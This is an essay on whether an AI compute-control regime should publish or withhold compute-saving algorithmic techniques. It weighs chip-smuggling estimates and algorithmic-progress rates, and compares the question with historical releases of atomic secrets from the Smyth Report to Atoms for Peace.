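# Should an AI safety regime publish restricted techniques when its chip controls leak?

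## How published methods make up for missing chips

A government, or a group of governments, that limits artificial intelligence by controlling computer chips has to decide what to do about discoveries that make chips matter less. Training a modern AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, and the size of a training run is measured by the number of these operations, called FLOP. Suppose a researcher finds a method that produces the same model with half the FLOP. Law-abiding developers would want it, but so would a company training a forbidden model on chips the authorities never found, because the method would help it as much as doubling its chips. The authorities can publish the method, keep it secret, or try to stop people from looking for such methods.

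Compute controls are rules on who may own, buy or use large numbers of AI chips. They include export bans, limits on training runs and monitoring of data centers. Some are already in force. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Others are only proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt.

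*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for starting with chips. A large cluster draws so much power that it is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to hand chips over, anyone can count them, and very few companies can make them. Algorithms are harder to control because a method is easy to copy, and whoever gives it away still has it. The same paper lists better algorithms and the diversion of chips among the things that could make compute controls fail, and each problem makes the other worse.

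An evader here means a state, company or group that trains AI on chips outside the controls. A restricted technique is a method that a regime wants to limit because it makes AI more capable or reduces the computing power it needs.

### From a ban to full publication

The strictest option, which the draft treaty adopts, is to ban the research so that nobody who obeys the law finds the restricted technique. A ban also keeps the technique from the regime's own side, and it requires the authorities to monitor people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the research.

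A milder rule lets the research continue but has developers disclose their methods only to inspectors. Inspectors who know a method know what a small cluster can now do and can tighten the limits to match, but they might also leak it. Alternatively, a regime could publish a redacted account, stating that a method exists and how much computing it saves but not how it works. Outside scientists would then know how fast the limits were going out of date, but evaders would also learn that the method was possible. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, describes a proof-of-concept effect in which everybody else tries to follow once one project has shown that a new level is possible. The most open option is full publication, which a proposal called AI 2040 favors for nearly all frontier research, though it would keep secret the model weights, the learned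 numbers that make up a trained model.

Nobody can take back a publication. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reviews how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips only difficult to reverse. But secrecy doesn't last forever, since an evader may discover the method independently, hire someone who knows it, or steal it. Withholding a method therefore only lengthens the time an evader needs to obtain it. How much a month of delay helps depends on how many chips are outside the regime's control and how fast methods are improving.

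### Chips and methods on one scale

Researchers compare the two with a simple product, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out roughly like this:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of FLOP that chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times fewer FLOP today's methods need than some older set of methods to reach the same capability, and algorithmic progress is the improvement in that number over time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, according to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. By that estimate, adopting the transformer helped a developer as much as having 7.2 times as many chips.

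An evader's effective computing power is its number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, so publication can cancel out enforcement. If the police seize half of an evader's chips in the same month that a journal publishes a method twice as efficient, the evader can do as much as it could before.

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Two years is long enough to deter most cheats, as the treaty intends. But if methods improve threefold a year, they will be nine times as efficient after two years. A model as capable as one that originally took 10^24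 FLOP would then take about 1.1 × 10^23, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 81 days.

To keep the evader at two years, the regime would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to fewer than two. The treaty's drafters make the same argument for restricting research, saying that the size of cluster inspectors must find shrinks threefold every year, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. Small clusters are also harder to find. The drafters think data centers with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, that it's unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate.

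The drafters set the limit below the level at which they expected models built with 2025 methods to be dangerous, partly to leave room for this kind of progress, so eighty-one days is not the time until a catastrophe. Still, progress uses up a ninefold margin in two years, even at a rate that now looks slow.

### How many chips escape

The American export controls on China, the largest real test of compute controls so far, have leaked far more than sixteen chips. Ansari points out that these controls depend on someone checking who ends up using a chip and spotting diversion through third countries, and that they provide no way to do either.

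Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is an amount of AI hardware with the computing power of one H100.) The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

Smugglers don't report their sales, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from each end of the trade. At the export end, its researchers added up the chips that, according to indictments and news investigations, had left the legal supply chain or gone missing, and got nearly 300,000 H100e. Most of these came from two cases: $2.5 billion of chips that employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted through a front company, and tens of thousands of chips apparently missing from the Malaysian data centers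 of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The researchers then lowered the total to allow for false or overstated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This guess is the biggest source of uncertainty in the export-side estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each seemed to handle, based on reporters' findings, and added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. That gave about 700,000. The headline figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the lower one. It still lands near the higher one because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, averaging two such lopsided distributions pushes the median up.

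So the 660,000 estimate is uncertain. It is in line with earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, but this agreement is weak support because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the think tank too. Customs records are a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, though the gap doesn't prove that smuggling occurred.

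Chinese companies also rent chips in data centers abroad, which American rules generally allow. Epoch AI's figure excludes these chips, but a newer one includes them. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) wrote in November that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Smuggled chips pose a different problem from rented ones, because nobody can cut off a server in an unknown building the way a cloud company can cut off a customer.

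These numbers are huge compared with the treaty's sixteen chips. One percent of Epoch AI's median, or 6,600 H100e, would get through 10^24 FLOP in under two days if those chips were in one cluster and ran as efficiently as the sixteen. An evader with that many chips could break the treaty's limit without better methods, but would need them to get far past it. The comparison is a little unfair to the treaty, because China would be a founding member and would have promised to help find the chips. But the danger, as Barnett notes, comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, so a regime can track nearly every chip and still miss enough for a large training run.

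### How fast methods improve

Barnett estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by 3× to 60× a year, an awkwardly wide range for setting policy. The lower estimates tend to cluster. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, cites three estimates of about 3× or 4×, including one from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei.

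The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3× figure goes back to a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who used models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only gains in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and also counted gains from later stages. For each score level on an index of benchmarks, he fitted a line to the models that had set a new low for the computing needed to reach it. The computing needed fell by nearly 60× a year on the average of these lines, weighted by his own judgment, and by 16× on the median line. He estimates the true figure at 20×, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 200×.

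Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the computing needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. He distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models. Although an evader mostly wants to repeat what others have done, catch-up overstates what an evader could gain from reading papers. Some of it comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computing. But distillation requires access to the larger model, which a published method doesn't provide.

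The data are also thin. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) used much the same line-fitting method as Scher, got estimates from 2× to 400× with a median near 10×, and called the method "quite unreliable". Their preferred approach gave 6×, but Scher objects that it relies on just 12 models, all from the Llama series. His own estimates range from 2× to about 30,000× a year depending on the score level, and a reader of his post thought that spread suggested the method doesn't work. The same reader attributed the high result to two inefficient models. Scher reran the numbers without them and got 44× and 16×. The reader conceded the point but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks.

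The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Here is how each rate would affect the two-year training run on 16 H100s.

| Estimate | Fall in computing needed, per year | Same capability on 16 H100s, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pre-training only) | 3× | 81 days |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (preferred approach) | 6× | 20 days |
| Epoch AI (best guess) | 10× | 7 days |
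| Scher (considered view, catch-up) | 20× | 2 days |
| Scher (weighted average, catch-up) | 60× | 5 hours |

The table's bottom rows are hard to take literally because nobody has shown that such rates can persist for two years. There are also reasons to think that published methods would deliver less than the table suggests. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. A paper can explain how a company cleaned its data without releasing the data, on which the leading companies spend billions. Some methods also help mainly in very large training runs, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two such methods.

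The value of secrecy still depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If withholding every new method keeps an evader six months behind, improvement of 3× a year would leave the evader's effective compute lower by a factor of 1.7 than it would otherwise be. At 10× a year the factor is about 3, and at 60× it is nearly 8.

### Who gains from a better method

Publishing a method helps large developers as well as evaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because of both cheaper hardware and better methods. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability, including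 for the biggest spenders. In their model, large developers therefore reach each new capability first. Smaller companies reach it later and individuals later still, by which time the large developers have more advanced capabilities.

A leading developer might have 100 times as many chips as an evader. If a method that is ten times as efficient becomes public, both get ten times as much effective compute, and the ratio stays at 100 to 1. If the leader keeps the method to itself, the ratio rises to 1,000 to 1.

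Whether publication has done harm here depends on what the regime fears. If the danger begins once models reach a certain capability, such as being able to help someone design a biological weapon, then the evader's tenfold gain matters, and the leader's head start helps only if it can be turned into a defense. Pilz and colleagues see some hope of that in cybersecurity, where a stronger model can find weaknesses before weaker models exploit them, but less in biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for what a somewhat worse one has designed. If the danger instead depends on relative capability, as in a contest where one side's model has to beat the other's, a gain that everyone shares leaves the evader about as far behind as before.

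The basic model assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues admit this was already untrue in 2023, because the leading companies had stopped publishing theirs. The model also assumes that more performance always brings some benefit. Where it doesn't, the leaders reach a ceiling and the others catch up.

A safety regime can cap by law what its own members build, either by banning new methods or by lowering the FLOP limit each time methods improve. Members then can't use a published method to pull ahead, so they gain very little from publication, while an evader gets the full benefit. If members may keep training better models, they gain from publication too, and they stay ahead because they have most of the chips. That lead gives some protection against a rival, but not against an evader who only needs to reach a fixed level of capability once.

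## The Smyth Report of 1945 and the first rules for releasing atomic secrets

In August 1945, within days of using the atomic bomb, the United States had to decide how much to publish about it. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, had worked since 1942 under President Roosevelt's demand for "absolute secrecy". American planes bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9. On the evening of August 11 the War Department released what became known as the Smyth Report, a book-length history of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. The historian Alex Wellerstein knows of no other secret weapon whose history came out within days of its first use (Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*).

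General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was also buying up the world's uranium, much as a chip regime would try to control chips. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, puts Groves's share of the known supply at 97%. The government was therefore deciding how much to tell other countries about using a material it hoped they couldn't get.

### Why the Army wanted a book

Some of the scientists wanted a public account because they thought voters would need one. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the project's senior administrators, urged the Secretary of War to release a fairly detailed history once the Army had used the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* quotes their letter and Smyth's preface, in which he argued that citizens could not make wise policy decisions without information.

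Groves also wanted the report released because he feared many small leaks. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, and after Hiroshima reporters would be questioning them. Without guidance, each would have to guess what he was allowed to say. Once the report was out, they could discuss anything in it, but were to assume that everything else was still secret and that revealing it could be punished under the Espionage Act. Wellerstein concludes in his book *Restricted Data* that "disclosure could be a form of control as well", as quoted in a review by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

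The Americans needed British consent under a wartime agreement, and the British disliked the idea of publishing the report. James Chadwick, the head of their scientific mission, couldn't see why anyone would publish it. He agreed after Groves and Conant persuaded him that a report might help protect the facts that mattered most. President Truman made the final decision on August 9.

In 1962, Smyth wrote in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that he found it curious that both the people who wanted to reveal as much as possible and those who wanted to reveal as little as possible had supported him. He believed events had proved the boundary argument right. That is hard to check, because we can't compare postwar America with one in which the report was never published. A boundary also restrains only people who intend to respect it, and the most damaging leaks came from spies.

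### Possibility, routes and execution

A government can reveal that a weapon is possible, which routes to it work, or how to follow one of them. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was possible, which Smyth called "the great disclosure". Physicists in many countries already knew that splitting uranium released energy and that a chain reaction might be explosive, and they understood the principles behind the project's methods for separating uranium. But they didn't know whether a practical weapon could be built.

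In *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, Quist counts the two bombings as the first two declassifications, since Nagasaki showed that plutonium, like uranium, would work in a bomb. But an observer could learn this only by knowing what was in the bomb, which nobody could tell from the flash.

The bombings revealed much less about how to make bomb material. A foreign physicist could list the possible methods, but he couldn't tell which had worked on an industrial scale until the Smyth Report identified them. Groves allowed this disclosure because he thought people would soon piece together the general outline from newspapers anyway. Critics objected at the time that the general outline was the valuable part, because a country that started with the right methods would work out the details itself.

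Groves tried to keep secret how to carry the routes out. In the spring of 1945 Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, wrote rules for what could go into the report. An item had to be worth including, either because readers needed it to understand the project or because it would really help working scientists. It also had to be safe to release, and the rules allowed several grounds for thinking so:

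- competent scientists already knew it;
- they could guess it from what they knew, plus the news that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on the production of bombs;
- fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Quist reads the rules more strictly. On his reading, even an item that scientists already knew could be released only if it was also irrelevant to production or easy to rediscover. But the text he quotes has "or" between being already known and the other two conditions, and Wellerstein also treats the grounds as alternatives.

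The rule about guessing was based on the fact that the bombing had already revealed the project's success, so there was little point in hiding whatever followed from it. Under the rule about fifteen scientists, a secret's value depended on how long keeping it would delay others. Groves was willing to release information that a small team could find out within a year.

The report left out the construction of the bomb, nearly all the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves reasoned that ordinary scientists could hardly do such work without materials they couldn't get, so this information failed the college-laboratory test. Smyth also withheld the nature of the barriers in the gaseous diffusion plant that separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to War on the Rocks, a Union Carbide executive had told officials in 1945 that the Soviets would need five years to develop such a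 barrier and at least ten to build the plant.

Most of what remained was physics. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argues that this is why people still think of the bomb as the work of physicists, when it also took thousands of chemists, metallurgists and engineers. Wellerstein agrees that the security rules favored physics, but he gives more weight than most readers of her work do to physicists' dominance of the project and their sense that the bomb was theirs.

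### The Tolman Committee

Most of the project's technical papers were still secret, and in November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a policy on releasing them. Tolman formed a committee of seven leading project scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, which sent in its first report on November 17. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later helped run the system, wrote in *Physics Today* in 1950 that the report was still largely the basis of American policy (Manley).

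The committee doubted that hiding scientific information could make the country safer in the long run. Its members thought there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much of it if war was likely within five or ten years, but they expected such control to weaken the United States "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

Their criteria had reviewers weigh benefits against harms. The case for release was stronger if an item would advance civilian or military science or technology, if people outside the project already largely knew it, or if they could readily get it "by theory or minor experimentation". The case was weaker if publication would endanger military security, weaken the American position in international talks or harm the government's patents. The committee also considered releasing information simply because nobody could keep it secret, but decided against it,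 which makes sense if the aim is only delay.

The committee sorted information into three classes. It recommended releasing basic science, medical research and elementary reactor theory immediately. The theory and operation of the plants that made bomb material would be released later, at a date that depended on how international relations developed. Weapon design, stockpile figures and key technological achievements would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really receded.

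This policy dealt with rediscovery less precisely than the Smyth rules had. The committee dropped the fifteen scientists and the one-year limit, so reviewers had to judge for themselves what a rival could readily find out. Manley describes the arguments that followed. One was over whether to withhold the project's value for a physical constant, accurate to 2%, when outsiders already knew it to within 10%. Another was over whether collecting harmless facts in one volume would be dangerous, or whether any serious competitor would collect them himself. Reviewers often assumed that another country would develop the bomb much as the United States had, which Manley thought was difficult to prove or disprove.

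Manley pointed out that an accurate definition of what is secret reveals some of the secret. The committee's list of topics gave an overall picture of the project, so the committee recommended that each reviewer see only the part of the list he needed.

According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, the reviewers had released about 500 documents by the end of 1946, but many outside scientists dismissed them as insignificant. The four senior reviewers, including Manley, wanted to release information faster. In August 1946, they told Groves that "the facts of nature" could not stay classified for long, and that trying to hide them for even a year or two was bad for the country.

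### Secret unless released

Congress took a stricter line in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The only exceptions were data that a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without harming national defense and security. Information in these fields was secret from the moment it existed, even if nobody had stamped it secret, until the commission released it.

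Because the definition covered "all data", it could apply to information that people had worked out without the government's help. A court tested this power in 1979, when a magazine tried to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. FAS notes that officials classified privately produced nuclear information as recently as 2001.

The legal standard was also harder to meet than Tolman's. His committee had weighed the benefits of publication against the harm, whereas the Act allowed release only if the commission found that publication would not harm security. Quist says this was difficult to conclude because almost any technical information might help an adversary in some way.

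In practice the commission was more generous than this suggests. The Act also directed it to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas, and the commission kept Tolman's policy. In 1947 its reviewers examined about 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them. But secrecy spread to work that the committee had never meant to restrict. Manley blamed a "postwar fear psychosis" in which people treated anything connected with the atom as a closely guarded secret. It was September 1948 before the commission officially recognized areas of research as unclassified from the start. The Act also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The Atoms for Peace program reversed this policy in the 1950s.

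### What Soviet spies had already supplied

The Soviet Union, the rival American officials worried about most, knew a great deal before Hiroshima. David Holloway, a Stanford historian, wrote the first comprehensive history of the Soviet project, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), and described the project's beginnings in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

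Some of what the Soviets knew came from open journals. Early in the war, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated how much material a bomb would need, starting from a paper published by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain. Peierls used the same paper for the secret memorandum that set off the British bomb effort. He later recalled wondering whether he should have published the paper.

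In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow the secret Maud Report, in which a committee of British physicists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. The Soviets did not act on it at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. Later Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviets at Los Alamos, sent what Holloway calls a rather detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov decided to follow the Manhattan Project's route, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

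Before the Smyth Report appeared, Soviet intelligence had learned that a bomb was feasible, which routes the Americans were taking and much about how to carry out one of them. But the Soviet project was still small in May 1945, when Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the project into a crash program, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction. The bombing made Stalin willing to spend more, though Kurchatov can't have learned much physics from it.

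Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with one in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing. Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would build one, and Stalin signed the Soviet decrees within a month. Truman had revealed only that his government thought the weapon worth trying, not that it was possible.

### The Russian edition

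The Soviets translated the Smyth Report quickly. Holloway writes that the Russian text was in type by mid-November 1945. About 30,000 copies were published in January 1946, and Holloway describes several occasions when Soviet scientists consulted the report about a problem in their own work.

The Smyth Report may have helped the Soviet project most by giving thousands of people a general picture that only a handful had been allowed to see. Moscow already had Fuchs's reports, but very few people could see them, while any engineer could read the Smyth Report. Kurchatov couldn't say where his information came from, so some colleagues credited him with marvelous intuition, and others believed that a second Soviet team was working on the same problems. The claim that publication helped in this way is an inference from who could read what, and there is no estimate of how much time it saved.

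One sentence in the report shows how closely the Soviets read it. The Army's first edition, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned that by-products of the chain reaction had unexpectedly come close to stopping the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, an effect called poisoning. Groves had considered the sentence a borderline case, and it was missing from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian translation with both versions. The translators had worked mainly from the Princeton edition but had included the missing sentence word for word. Its removal meant that anyone who compared the editions could see which information the Americans regretted releasing.

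Kramish's comparison doesn't show that the sentence saved Soviet reactor builders any time. The sentence warned them of an obstacle but didn't explain how to get past it. In 1962 Smyth still listed the effect among the major secrets his report had kept. The report had withheld the technical explanation, but it had revealed that there had been trouble.

### How much time the Soviets saved

The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949. A year later Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had sped up their work by one to two years, according to a news report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Dean knew what Fuchs had known, but had little information about what the Soviets could have done without him. Holloway, who interviewed Soviet participants, thinks stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation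 of New York (1995). He also thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without them.

Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to work fast. Yet in *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that spies, rather than physicists, were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. They had an interest in saying so, but both accounts can be true. The stolen design saved the physicists work, but the country still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium.

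That industrial work also limits how much time information could have saved. Getting a design a year earlier doesn't bring the first test forward by a year if the project has no plutonium. Gordin argues that the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet heavy industry slowed the project most. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, and problems with the first plutonium production reactor shut it down for a year. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year by itself in building the first Soviet experimental reactor. Groves's uranium monopoly helped slow the project until Soviet prospectors found large deposits in East Germany in 1946.

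These estimates all concern stolen secrets or captured uranium. Smyth thought it was impossible to tell how much his report had helped, and he suspected that neither it nor the spying had mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain of success. He was not a neutral judge, but the Soviet experience with uranium enrichment gives some support to his view that the report was not a blueprint. Soviet engineers could read in 1945 which enrichment methods had worked for the Americans, and they had help from spies and captured German specialists, but they still took about six years, until 1951, to produce highly enriched uranium.

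Smyth also wrote that he stopped doubting the decision to publish once he learned how much the spies had taken. That is a reasonable defense with respect to the Soviet Union, but the report was also available to every country without a spy at Los Alamos. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on the French nuclear program, called its details "invaluable" to any country starting out, because nothing is more useful than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. Even so, he thought publication had been wise on balance because, much as Groves had argued, silence would have led to more leaks.

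Secrecy also made it harder for Americans to judge how long their monopoly would last. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who had less access to secret information, estimated five years. Gordin points out that few forecasters besides Groves knew about the uranium monopoly, that intelligence agencies couldn't freely combine what they knew, and that nobody explicitly allowed for Soviet spying. Groves knew more about the spying than the others, but he seems to have left it out too.

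## Atoms for Peace and the release of reactor and reprocessing methods, 1953 to 1958

On December 8, 1953, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States wanted to help other countries use atomic energy peacefully. His Atoms for Peace program reversed the 1946 ban on such help. The United States would offer reactors, fuel, training and technical information straight away, and use the offer to persuade other countries to accept safeguards. These are the inspections and bookkeeping that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

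Secrecy had lost much of its appeal by then. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952, the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, and several European countries had small reactors. Eisenhower also wanted people to associate atomic energy with something besides Hiroshima, and American companies hoped to sell reactors abroad.

But a uranium reactor makes plutonium. A country that can separate the plutonium from the used fuel, through a chemical process called reprocessing, has material for a bomb. American officials knew this. A 1946 government report on international control had concluded that atomic weapons and civilian atomic energy needed the same industry and technology, as Miller notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017).

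The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the United States sign cooperation agreements with governments that promised not to use American help for weapons. A 1957 National Security Council report, quoted by Miller, argued that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would "enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Eisenhower had proposed in his speech, began work in Vienna that year, both to promote nuclear energy and to inspect it. Foreign scientists also came to the United States to study, many at a school that Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened for them in 1955.

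### What the United States released

The 1954 Act also made declassification easier, since the Atomic Energy Commission now had to find only that a release carried no "undue risk". In April 1955 the commission began to release most of what it knew about civilian reactors. According to Quist, 35 scientists and engineers at Oak Ridge had reviewed 30,773 secret reports by the following February. They declassified 10,916 and lowered another 8,574 to Confidential, the lowest grade of secrecy. American companies could read the Confidential reports if their staff held a new clearance that required only a limited background check.

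The releases got their largest audience at a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which met in Geneva from August 8 to 20, 1955. Seventy-three countries took part, and the proceedings ran to more than a thousand papers. Reviewers went through about 11,000 documents in connection with the conference, according to Quist, and much of what the Americans presented came from declassifications that they had agreed with Britain and Canada the previous October. Before a second Geneva conference, in September 1958, reviewers examined about 10,000 more. (Quist dates it to 1957, apparently by mistake.)

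The commission declassified reprocessing methods after reactor methods. Between December 1956 and February 1957 it released almost all the basic chemistry and practical technology of treating spent fuel, except some details specific to military reactors and to reactors that made plutonium for weapons. Another review then released 9,076 of 18,677 secret documents. By January 1960 nearly everything about isolating and handling plutonium was public. Quist remarks that this information was as useful for making weapons as for the power industry.

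These counts measure the reviewers' effort better than they measure how much foreign engineers learned. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) distinguishes between information and documents. A decision to declassify a single fact might free hundreds of reports, or none if each also contained something secret. Officials often announced a decision only to other classification officers, and everyone else learned of it when scientists published or went to meetings. The list also shows that civilian power reactors, reprocessing and heavy water production are now mostly unclassified, but uranium enrichment is not.

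The reprocessing methods were published for domestic reasons as well as for foreign policy. The December 1956 guide was meant primarily to let American industry build and run civilian reactors and their processing plants. The commission expected power companies to recycle plutonium as fuel.

The US government withheld evidence that plutonium from power reactors could be used in weapons, which would have helped outsiders judge the risk. For decades the public believed that such plutonium was unsuitable. *Secrecy and nuclear power* (Cochran, 1981) reports that the government had theoretical evidence early on and experimental evidence from 1957. It briefed several foreign nuclear programs privately in November 1976 and told the public in 1977 that it had tested a weapon made from such plutonium. During the main years of Atoms for Peace, voters and members of Congress therefore could not read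 why the plutonium separation methods available to foreign engineers mattered for power reactors.

### How India got its plutonium

India's program used almost everything that Atoms for Peace offered. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led it, presided over the 1955 Geneva conference. American institutions trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers between 1955 and 1974. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a large research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. Heavy water allows a reactor to use natural uranium, so India didn't depend on anyone for enriched fuel. The reactor started up in 1960. India had promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but inspectors had no right to check.

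India needed a separation plant to extract the plutonium. It began building one at Trombay, near Bombay, in 1961 and had it running by 1964. The plant used the standard American process, which the commission had largely declassified by then. Besides published papers, India had help from Vitro International, an American engineering company that worked on the plant's design.

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. India called the explosion peaceful and therefore within its promises. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but the United States said little. Cochran notes that the American public learned only two years later that American heavy water had helped make the plutonium, and only because Congress insisted.

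The reactor, CIRUS, would have been the hardest part for India to replace, and without a reactor of this kind the separation plant would have had no plutonium to separate. India didn't start up a large research reactor of its own design, Dhruva, until 1985, a quarter of a century after CIRUS. It might have built one sooner if it had had no alternative, but it would also have needed heavy water, which few countries made.

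The training is harder to value because it contributed to every part of the program. Engineers who had studied in American laboratories could run the reactor, and they could also understand a declassified report on reprocessing and use it. The same report would have been much less useful to a country without such engineers.

Publication spared India much of the work of developing a separation process, which would otherwise have taken years of laboratory research and trial plants, though there is no good estimate of how many. The plant was running about ten years before India's 1974 test, and India's leaders spent much of that time arguing over whether they wanted a bomb at all. India might still have been able to test in 1974 even if secrecy had delayed the plant by several years, although the designers needed plutonium for experiments well before the explosion. Publication more clearly gave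 India the option of building a bomb sooner. India was separating plutonium in 1964, the year China tested its first bomb, and from then on it was much closer to being able to respond.

The device itself was Indian work, since Atoms for Peace did not include weapon designs.

### What the statistics measure

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) looked for a link between civilian help and weapons programs, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

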